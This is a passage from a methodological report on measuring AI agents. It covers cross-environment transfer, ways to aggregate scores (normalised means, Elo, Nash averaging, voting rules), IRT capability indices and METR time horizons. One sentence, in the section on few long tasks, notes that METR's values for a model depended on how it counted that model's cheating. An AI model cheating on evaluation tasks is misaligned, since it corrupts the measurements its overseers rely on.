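| One kind of job under changing conditions | Tasks from changed conditions or a new environment | Bookings at an airline with different tools and rules |
| Many kinds of job in one domain | Kinds of job the agent has not practised | Lost luggage, after training on bookings and refunds |
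| Any domain | Whole domains | Software repair, after training on customer service |

A split by task, which uses some of an environment's tasks for training and the rest for testing, supports only the first claim. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of split matters. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five text-based environments.

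One experiment trained models only on an environment's easier tasks and tested them on its harder ones. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the larger model's score on hard tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on all the tasks, including hard ones, raised it to 81.9, so the model gained nearly as much from the easier tasks alone.

In another experiment, they trained the model in one environment and tested it in the other four. The results for the larger model, in points, were:

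| Training environment | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving through a grid world) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Across the five training environments, the larger model gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it had trained and 3.4 in the others. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3, respectively. In 12 of the 40 tests in an unfamiliar environment, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one.

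The split by environment is stricter because the agent can't rely on what tasks in one environment have in common. For example, ALFWorld answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens", so an untrained agent can fail repeatedly without learning why. A trained agent knows which commands work. That knowledge helps with every other ALFWorld task, even new ones, but is of little use in a web shop.

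Habits learned in one environment can even hurt performance in another. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues found that agents trained there came to rely on the list, and the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Training on SearchQA raised the same model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, apparently because both environments reward well-chosen search terms. That gain counts as transfer to something new if the tester splits tasks by environment, but it might not if the tester splits them by domain and treats both as search tasks.

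The gap between the two kinds of split reflects both familiarity and the different skills that shopping and crafting require. The models are also small and several generations old, and each was trained in a single environment. Xi and colleagues trained another model on all five environments together. It did well in all of them, but none of the five was left for testing transfer.

The choice of training environments may matter as much as their number. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that agents transfer better after training in environments that show them a lot of information and require complex planning. Commercial developers may well train on many more environments than these studies did, which could improve transfer. Outside testers usually don't know which environments a developer used, so they can be sure that a test environment is new to the agent only if they build it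 themselves.

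## How can results from unlike tasks be combined into one ranking?

Xi and colleagues measured transfer by averaging an agent's gains over several environments, so a point in a simulated shop counted the same as a point in a grid world. Treating points as equal is a bigger problem when one task is scored by success rate, another by game points in the thousands, and a third by cost in dollars. Tasks also differ in difficulty and in how widely agents' scores vary. Any average over such tasks involves a choice of weights, which can determine which agent ranks first.

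### Human-normalised scores

Reinforcement-learning researchers met this problem on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of more than 50 Atari video games with very different scoring systems. Their usual solution is the human-normalised score, which rescales each game so that random play gets 0 and a reference human gets 1:

normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

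If random play earns 200 points, the human 1,200 and the agent 700, the agent's normalised score is 0.5. An agent that outplays the human scores above 1, sometimes far above it.

Rescaling gives the games a common unit, but the average still weights them unequally. In an average over M games, one extra raw point in a game adds 1 / (M × (human score − random score)) to the result, so a game in which the reference human played badly gets a large weight.

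Language-model benchmarks such as AgentBench, which tests models as agents in eight environments, involve similar choices. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* that AgentBench calculates its overall score by dividing each model's result on a task by the average result on that task. A point on a task with an average of 10 therefore counts five times as much as a point on a task with an average of 50. These weights depend on which models were tested, because the averages do.

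### Mean, median and interquartile mean

Suppose agent A has normalised scores of 10, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 on five tasks, and agent B has 0.5 on each. A has the higher mean because of its score on one task, but B has the higher median and wins the other four tasks.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) criticise both the mean and the median in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. A few extreme tasks can dominate the mean. For example, two Atari algorithms had normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond. The median, by contrast, might not fall even if an agent scored zero on nearly half of the tasks. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. They also suggest the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as 1, with no extra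 credit for exceeding it.

Now suppose the benchmark's designers add four near-copies of the first task, on which both agents score as they did on the original.

| Summary | A, five tasks | B, five tasks | A, nine tasks | B, nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.16 | 0.5 | 5.64 | 0.5 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.2 | 0.5 | about 6 | 0.5 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
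| Tasks won | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

With nine tasks, agent A wins on every measure, although neither agent has changed. None of these measures accounts for the fact that five of the tasks are nearly the same.

The ranking also depends on the reference human. If the human on the first of the five original tasks had scored 20 times as far above random play, A's score there would be 0.5 and B's 0.025. B would then have the higher mean, 0.405 against 0.26, even though neither agent's play had changed.

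### One hundred training runs on Atari

Agarwal and colleagues also examined how much chance affects such summaries. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits an algorithm to two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Most published results on it came from three or five runs per game. Each run trains the algorithm again from the start, so the results include training noise, which error bars for language-model agents almost always leave out.

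The team trained five well-known algorithms 100 times on every game. It repeatedly drew small sets of these runs and recalculated the median each time, to see what a researcher with fewer runs might have reported. The medians varied so much that some published comparisons were probably wrong. For example, the algorithm OTR had a higher published median than DER, but the full data suggest that DER may be better.

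The median was also biased when there were few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the one with 100 by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a competitor. To see how large an improvement researchers could detect, the team compared SPR with a copy whose scores had been artificially raised. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to detect a 25% increase and 100 runs to detect a 10% increase. They needed far fewer runs using the interquartile mean.

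Some of the apparent progress came from differences in scoring rules. The algorithm CURL was reported to have a higher median score than DER, but its developers had based its score on the best results it reached rather than its final ones. When DER was scored the same way, it did far better than CURL's published results.

Since few teams can do 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval calculated with a stratified bootstrap. A program draws runs at random with replacement, separately for each task, until it has as many as the original test. It then recalculates the summary, and repeats the whole process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated summaries form the interval. On Atari 100k, the method worked well with ten runs per game, but the intervals were too narrow with three.

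They also recommend performance profiles, which show the whole distribution of scores. For every threshold τ, the profile gives the share of runs with a higher score:

F(τ) = (1 / MN) · (number of runs with a normalised score above τ)

Here M is the number of tasks and N is the number of runs on each. In the five-task example, B's curve stays at 100% until 0.5 and then falls to zero. A's curve falls to 20% at 0.2 and stays there until 10. The curves cross, so the better agent depends on whether a user needs moderate scores everywhere or one outstanding result. Real curves often cross too. On the full Atari benchmark, the algorithm IQN seems better than Rainbow at thresholds of 2 and above, and worse below 2.

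These tools suit scores with many possible values. They work badly on individual pass-or-fail results, where the interquartile mean would be 0 for an agent that solves 20% of its tasks and 1 for an agent that solves 80%. To use the interquartile mean for language-model agents, a tester should first calculate a success rate for each benchmark.

### Elo ratings

Elo, a rating system from chess, avoids the problem of units by using only wins and losses. It gives each agent i a rating rᵢ and predicts the chance that i beats j as

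p̂ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

After each match, the winner's rating rises by K(1 − p̂) and the loser's falls by the same amount, where p̂ is the winner's predicted chance of winning and K is usually 16 or 32. An unexpected win therefore changes the ratings more than an expected one.

A tester can rank agents across tasks by treating each task as a match between every pair of agents, which the higher score wins. If agent B beats agent A on four of five tasks, B leads by about 241 Elo points. Adding four near-copies of the task A won gives A five wins out of nine and a lead of about 39 points.

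A single rating can't represent a cycle, in which A tends to beat B, B beats C and C beats A. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues found such a cycle among three Go programs in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). The version of AlphaGo with a value network beat the version with a policy network in 70% of games. The policy version always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Ratings fitted to these and five other programs wrongly predicted that the policy version would usually beat the value version and that the value version would usually beat Zen. A model that added two numbers per agent to the rating correctly predicted the likely winner of all three matches.

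Copied agents also distort Elo ratings. Lanctot and colleagues give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to these figures predict that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63%, because the many close matches against B outweigh the lopsided results between A and C. This can happen in practice if a developer enters many slightly different versions of one model. An agent that beats that model gains rating from each version.

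### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging so that copies make no difference. The method starts with a table of scores S, with a row for each agent and a column for each task, and rescales every column to run from 0 to 1. It then treats the table as a game between two imaginary players, in which one chooses agents to get high scores and the other chooses tasks to get low scores. Each player can assign probabilities to several options instead of choosing just one.

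The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. If there are several, the method takes the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. An agent's rating is its average score under the task player's probabilities qⱼ:

rating of agent i = Σⱼ qⱼ Sᵢⱼ

In the example with two agents, rescaling gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0 on the first task, and the reverse on the other four. The task player puts half of the weight on the first task and one eighth on each of the others, so both agents get a rating of 0.5. When the four near-copies of the first task are added, they share its half of the weight with it, at a tenth each, and the agents still tie.

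However, the method treats B's four wins as if they came from a single task. If those tasks test different skills, B deserves credit for being better at all of them, but the two agents' scores aren't enough to tell whether the skills differ. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect differences between tasks that don't affect the agents being tested.

"Re-evaluating Evaluation" applied Nash averaging to 20 Atari players on 54 games. The human player tied for first place with the best algorithms, and the paper concluded that better-than-human play on Atari had not yet been achieved. That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. At an equilibrium, all the agents used by the player who chooses agents must have the same rating, so the method itself produces ties at the top. The human could join the tie just by being hard to replace on a few games.

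Lanctot and colleagues found that very few tasks determine the result of Nash averaging. With eight algorithms on 54 Atari games, four algorithms tied for first place and only four games had any weight. When the team added a human and a random player, the tied group changed, and so did three of the four games. On AgentBench, with data from 2023, Nash averaging used two of the eight tasks and gave 86.5% of the weight to web shopping. GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping, but it tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo in the combined ranking.

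The most extreme case was a comparison of seven prompts for summarising text, scored on five tasks. Nash averaging used only two of the tasks. Prompt 6, which asked for simple words, beat each of the other prompts on more tasks than it lost, yet it came last in the Nash averaging ranking that Lanctot and colleagues print, which omits one of the seven prompts. The scores were close and there were only five tasks, so prompt 6's lead may be partly luck. Even so, a method that ignores three of the tasks is hard to recommend for choosing a prompt that has to work on all five.

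### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter whose ballot ranks the agents by their scores on it. Ballots need no common unit, so a task scored in seconds and a task scored in points can vote together. The team illustrates this with an invented pentathlon:

| Agent | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 | Event 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd |
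| B | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | 1st | 2nd |

A Condorcet winner is an agent that, compared with each other agent in turn, wins on more tasks than it loses. Here C is the Condorcet winner, because it beats both A and B in three of five events.

The Borda rule gives an agent one point for each agent ranked below it on a ballot. A and C tie with six points each, and B has three. A catches up with C because it beats B in four events. When every pair meets equally often, Elo ratings depend only on total wins, so Elo also rates A and C equally.

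Maximal lotteries start from the margins M(x, y), the number of tasks on which x beats y minus the number on which y beats x. The method looks for probabilities p over the agents such that

Σₓ Σᵧ pₓ M(x, y) qᵧ ≥ 0

for every other set of probabilities q. In other words, an agent drawn at random using p does at least as well on average, measured by margins, as one drawn in any other way. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of 1. If the leading agents form a cycle, they share the probability. To get a full ranking, the tester removes the winners and repeats the procedure on the remaining agents.

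On the Atari data with eight algorithms, all nine voting rules ranked Rainbow first, and Rainbow was also the Condorcet winner. In a larger comparison of ten players, including a human, the rules disagreed about the human's rank. The human had the best score on 19 of the 54 games, more than any algorithm, and so came first under plurality voting, which counts only first places. Under the rules that always select a Condorcet winner, the human came seventh, because six algorithms each beat the human on more games than they lost. The human's rank against the best algorithms therefore depends on how much excellence on some games makes up for weakness on others.

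On AgentBench, GPT-4 came first under every rule. Applying maximal lotteries to 33,000 human comparisons of chatbots also revealed a cycle. RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat ChatGLM-6B by 20 votes, ChatGLM-6B beat GPT4All-13B-snoozy by two, and GPT4All-13B-snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B by two. The two-vote margins could easily be due to chance, so they are weak evidence of a real cycle.

Voting rules can also predict results. Lanctot and colleagues ranked players of the board game Diplomacy from about 28,000 games and tested the rankings on 3,000 others. Copeland's rule, which counts how many opponents an agent beats head to head, ordered the players in the test games more accurately than Elo did. The Borda rule was less accurate than Elo.

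### What voting gives up

Counting each task as one vote discards the size of a lead. If A scores 10 and B scores 0.5, A gets the same vote as it would for scoring 0.51. This is useful when the large number comes from an odd choice of units, but harmful when the difference is real and matters to the user. Small differences also count in full, so a gap well within the standard error can decide a task's vote.

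No deterministic voting rule has both Condorcet consistency and population consistency, two properties a tester might want. Condorcet consistency means that the rule always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one. Population consistency means that if two separate sets of tasks have one or more winners in common, every winner on the combined set must be one of those common winners. An example with nine tasks is enough to show that the two properties conflict.

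On the first three tasks, the rankings are A-B-C twice and B-A-C once, so A is the Condorcet winner. On the next six, they are B-A-C, A-C-B and C-B-A, twice each. Every agent is first, second and third equally often, and the three form a perfect cycle, so a rule that treats agents alike must declare a three-way tie. A is the only winner common to both sets, so population consistency requires A to win overall. But on all nine tasks together, B beats both A and C by five to four, so Condorcet consistency requires B to win.

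The Borda rule keeps population consistency and selects A, while Condorcet rules select B. Maximal lotteries satisfy both population consistency and the Condorcet criterion by returning probabilities. They give each agent a probability of one third on the six tasks but choose A with certainty on the other set, so the two sets share no result that the combined set must preserve. However, some comparisons end without a definite winner.

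Maximal lotteries and some other Condorcet rules also protect the ranking against copied agents, but not against copied tasks. In the example with agents A and B, B wins the vote on the five original tasks by four to one, but A wins by five to four once the near-copies are added. Lanctot and colleagues defend this because a method that ignores copies also prevents users from giving important tasks more weight by repeating them. On HELM, a large benchmark for language models, they counted the vote on toxicity five times and the votes on bias and fairness three times each. The original winner lost its place, and seven of the nine rules chose YaLM instead.

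That defence works only if someone has chosen the weights deliberately. A benchmark with 40 coding tasks and five customer-service tasks gives coding much more weight, which its designers may not have intended. A company that knows how often it needs each kind of work can average success rates weighted by those frequencies, and has little need for a voting rule. Voting is more useful when the units can't be compared or people can't agree on how much a point is worth.

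### Choosing which task to test next

All of these methods assume a complete table of results, which can take a lot of resources to produce. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) studies how to build a ranking while the results come in. In each round, an algorithm chooses one task and two agents, receives a score for each agent, and updates its ranking. The goal is to approach the true ranking in as few rounds as possible.

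The error measure ran from 0 to 1 and combined the share of the true top three agents that a ranking missed with the share of pairs among them in the wrong order. Each method's score was its average error over 10,000 rounds, so a method that found the right order early did better than one that found it late. The synthetic tests had eight agents and 50 tasks, and the rankings on individual tasks differed slightly or widely from a known true ranking. The Atari test sampled scores for eight players on 57 games, using published averages and standard deviations.

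| Method | Synthetic, similar tasks | Synthetic, varied tasks | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Ranked pairs (a Condorcet rule) | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| Proportional representation | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 |

Soft Condorcet Optimization adjusts ratings to reduce the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order. Proportional representation focuses on a smaller set of tasks whose rankings represent the variety in the whole benchmark. The Atari figure for Nash averaging comes from a version that updates after every score, while the synthetic figures come from one that recalculates the solution from all the data so far.

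Plain averaging was among the best methods on synthetic data and the worst on Atari. Averaging suits the synthetic tests because scores on every task came from the same range and had the same amount of noise. Atari scores are much less regular, even when each game is rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

The choice of "true" ranking also put averaging at a disadvantage on Atari. Nobody knows the true order of Atari players, so the team used the ranking that disagreed least with the rankings on individual games. Choosing a ranking this way is itself a voting rule, and it favours methods that count wins. The result shows that averages and votes produce different orders on Atari, but not which order is right.

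Elo did reasonably well in all three tests despite its known faults, and Lanctot and colleagues call it a consistently reliable choice. The evidence for selecting tasks deliberately rather than at random is weaker. Most of the methods, including Elo and Soft Condorcet Optimization, picked tasks at random. Proportional representation selected them deliberately and had the lowest error when task rankings varied widely, but on Atari its error was more than twice that of Soft Condorcet Optimization. A tester with a limited budget could start with random tasks and Elo, then check whether the leading agents change places under another method.

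## Can all tasks be placed on one scale of difficulty?

Averages, Elo ratings and votes rank agents, but they don't predict how an agent will do on a task it hasn't tried. To predict that, a tester also needs an estimate of the task's difficulty. Elo can be extended to provide one, because its formula also works when one of the opponents is a task.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every agent i an ability θᵢ and every task j a difficulty βⱼ. The chance that the agent solves the task is

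P(i solves j) = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The success rate is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 27% when it is one unit below.

A program estimates abilities and difficulties from a table of many agents' passes and failures on many tasks, by finding the values that make the table most probable. If every agent has attempted every task, the Rasch model ranks the agents in the same order as their success rates, so it adds little to a complete leaderboard. It is more useful when agents have attempted different tasks, since solving 40% of a hard set can take more ability than solving 60% of an easy one.

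Overlapping results make such comparisons possible. Suppose agents B and C were tested on different benchmarks, but agent A was tested on both. For simplicity, assume that all tasks within a benchmark are equally hard.

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 73% | 50% |
| Agent B | 50% | 27% (predicted) |
| Agent C | 88% (predicted) | 73% |

A is one unit above B on X, and C is one unit above A on Y, so C is two units above B, and the model can estimate the two missing scores, B's on Y and C's on X. These estimates depend on A's results. If A had memorised part of Y and scored 73% there instead of 50%, the model would estimate Y to be one unit easier and C one unit less able, even though C's own results were the same. One misleading score matters less when X and Y share many agents.

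### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links benchmarks in this way to give each model a single capability score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original version, which they fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, so about 80% were missing. Results on individual questions are often unavailable, so the index uses each model's average on a whole benchmark:

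expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b is how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. A steep benchmark separates models near its level well, but barely separates models that are all far above it or all far below it.

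The data alone don't determine a unique scale, because predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A score of 160 means only that a model is half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

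The current version estimates a range of plausible values for each model and publishes the average with a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval because every other model's uncertainty is relative to them. In Epoch AI's table of leading models, Claude Fable 5 has 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9), which is too close to show which is more capable. A model must have at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, since scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about its capability.

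The formula assumes scores can run from 0% to 100%, which is often false. Random guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and faulty tasks can make 100% impossible, as they do on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues also think the index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

Using averages also means that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both doubles its weight without adding any new results. Some scores come from developers, who may publish only their best ones. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and adding results from independent leaderboards, but different testers often use different scaffolds. Because the program fits all the results jointly, a model's ECI can change when other models' results are added.

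### Has progress sped up?

A common scale lets researchers test whether progress has sped up, even as old benchmarks saturate. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by about 0.35 units a year on their scale before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months, but it gave false positives in 38% of the simulations without any acceleration.

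METR applied the same reasoning to a single company in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's reading of the evidence.

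The comparison also requires a unit of capability to mean the same thing at every level. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a gain of 10 points should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on it. This linearity follows from the shape of the logistic curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

### Separate abilities for model and scaffold

The ECI gives a number to the model alone, although agent scores depend on the scaffold too. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimate the two separately:

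P(model m with scaffold s solves task j) = σ(θ_m + θ_s − βⱼ)

The team split ability into separate model and scaffold components so that they could link the leaderboards. The same combination of model and scaffold rarely appears on two leaderboards, but individual models and scaffolds often do. The team used public results for each task on four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, which tests whether agents can make programs faster.

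To test the formula, Ge and colleagues predicted the results of combinations of model and scaffold that were left out of the fitting data, though each model and scaffold appeared there in other pairings. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. On SWE-bench Verified the AUC was 0.930, close to the 0.949 of a statistical model fitted to all the data, including the results being predicted. Using each task's average success rate as the prediction gives 0.852, so much of the accuracy comes from differences in difficulty between tasks.

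These estimates can shorten a test. For a new pairing, the tester starts from θ_m + θ_s and picks the most informative task, which is the one with a predicted chance of success closest to 50%. The starting estimate alone was as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly chosen tasks. By about 40 tasks, the advantage had disappeared.

Adding a model's ability and a scaffold's ability implies that a good scaffold helps every model by the same amount on the ability scale. But in the ten-run experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, replacing nano-agent with R2E-Gym raised Qwen3-32B's score and nearly halved Devstral-2's, which no single ability value for R2E-Gym can explain. Bin and colleagues also report that the results of matched comparisons of terminal agents depended on the benchmark, which limited how far they could attribute the results to individual components.

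Ge and colleagues expect the assumption to weaken as developers train more models together with their own scaffolds. A safer design is to run every model with every scaffold on the same tasks, as *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) does for scientific agents. The tester can then see which pairings do better or worse than expected from the model and scaffold separately.

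### Human time as a measure of difficulty

A difficulty of 2.3 or an ECI of 155 means little to someone deciding what work to give an agent. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. To obtain these times, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and on 66 new, shorter ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives the remaining steps. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and a program then fits a logistic curve to its results:

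P(success on a task of length t) = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how fast success falls each time the task length doubles. This is the Rasch model with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty, plus a slope fitted to each AI model. The main change is that difficulty now comes from people's times rather than from the agents' results. *Bridge*, a 2026 study cited by Ge and colleagues, gives some support for treating the two measures as equivalent. It found that difficulties estimated from models' results rise linearly with the logarithm of human time.

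On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two values determine the logistic curve. Solving σ(x) = 0.8 gives x = 1.386, and the two horizons are log₂(289/27) = 3.42 doublings apart, so the slope β is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling. A one-hour task is log₂(289/60) = 2.27 doublings below the 50% horizon, so the predicted chance of success is σ(0.41 × 2.27), or about 71%.

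| Time for a skilled person | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The decline is gradual, so an agent with a horizon of nearly five hours may fail some shorter tasks and complete some longer ones. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself works.

### The choice of threshold

A 50% success rate is too low for most unattended work, and the time horizon is much shorter at higher thresholds. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the curve held at the extremes, the model's 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. That figure isn't credible as a measurement, because a few faulty tasks in the suite could produce a 1% failure rate on their own.

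The usual reason for choosing 50% is that the data fix the middle of a logistic curve better than its ends. The choice also matters less for trends than for levels. From the formula, the horizon at success rate p is

h_p = h · 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

If the slope β is the same for all models, every success threshold gives the same doubling time, because each horizon is a fixed multiple of the 50% horizon. If newer models have a different slope, the thresholds can give different trends and even rank two models differently. The 80% horizon is therefore more useful than the 50% horizon to a buyer who needs dependable results.

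### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite take a person 16 hours or more. Suppose an agent always solves some of these five and never solves the others, with a true average of 50% over tasks of this kind. The standard error from the choice of tasks is then √(0.25 / 5), or 22 percentage points. With Opus 4.5's slope, this error changes the horizon by a factor of about five in either direction. The shorter tasks also constrain the curve, but only if it keeps the same shape for longer tasks. METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, which depended on how METR counted cheating, lay far apart partly because the suite has so few long tasks.

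The horizons of earlier models were less sensitive to the task set. When METR introduced the enlarged suite in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of 33 models, and the new values generally fell within the earlier intervals (METR, 2026).

METR changed the suite again on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that time horizons still double roughly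 every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate used for the working-week figure.

Timing several experts on a task that takes weeks is expensive, so the recorded human completion times for such tasks are more likely to be estimates. Even a measured time depends on who does the work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist who knows the material might be up to ten times as fast.

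If all the task times were ten times too long, every horizon would be ten times too long as well, but the doubling time would be unchanged. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of ten equals about a year of progress. Errors that grow with task length are more serious. If people overestimate the times of long tasks but not of short ones, new models will seem to improve faster than they do. Random errors tend to flatten the curve of success rate against task length, which makes the 80% horizon look shorter.

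### Other kinds of work

METR's original tasks come mainly from software and related research, and an agent's time horizon can be much shorter in other kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.5's curve predicts 66% success on a software task that takes a person 1.6 hours, the median length of the desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 completed about a fifth of those desktop tasks. Stricter grading, which requires the agent to satisfy every checkpoint, explains part of the gap. Even so, tasks that take people the same time evidently differ in difficulty for an agent depending on the kind of work.

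Tasks that require judgment show a similar gap. According to Newsroom America's description of METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are harder to grade than code, so developers can't easily train models on them with verifiable rewards.

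Naam's main objection is that horizons are misleading even for software work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google released on how often their own employees' requests to AI succeeded. From these he derives 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He calculates that horizons projected from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

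Several differences could explain part of this gap. Employees know their own code, so they probably finish tasks faster than METR's testers, but even if they were ten times faster, the projections would still be three to four times too long. Employees also choose which tasks to hand over, and may choose ones they expect to be awkward. Naam compares the company data with projected horizons, so some of the gap may come from an error in the projection rather than in METR's measurements. His stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts, which a constant difference in working speed can't explain. However, five months is a short period, and the kinds of tasks employees delegate may have changed as the models improved.

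### How much one factor predicts

The ECI and the time horizon both reduce an agent to one main number. That works if agents that are better at one kind of task are usually better at others. Ho and colleagues compared their formula's predictions with actual scores using R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. The average R² was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the formula matches the data it was fitted to, which is an easier test than predicting new results.

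Their comparison with METR's time horizons is a more demanding test, because horizons were not among the 38 benchmarks. They used about 60% of the models to relate capability to the logarithm of the horizon, then predicted the horizons of the rest with an R² of 0.85. When they used scores from single benchmarks with enough data instead, the median R² was 0.62. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were less accurate than assigning every model the average horizon, even though that benchmark tests software work.

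That result supports a broad common factor, but the data cover only about 26 models, which leaves roughly ten for the check. Newer models also have both higher capability scores and longer horizons, and almost any two measures that improve with time would be strongly correlated. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the index can separate models released in the same month. The relationship between index points and horizon length may also change. Epoch AI's *FAQ* reports that 5 ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon when the index was launched, but makes no such claim for later models.

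Predicting results on an entirely new benchmark is harder. Ge and colleagues fitted their model to three benchmarks and predicted results on a fourth, using a language model's ratings of each task to estimate its difficulty. The AUC was 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO. A model that had also seen results on the new benchmark reached about 0.91 on both, but someone who needs a prediction before running any tests can't use such a model. Since that model also used a single scale, most of the loss must come from judging how hard unseen tasks are, rather than from treating ability as one number.

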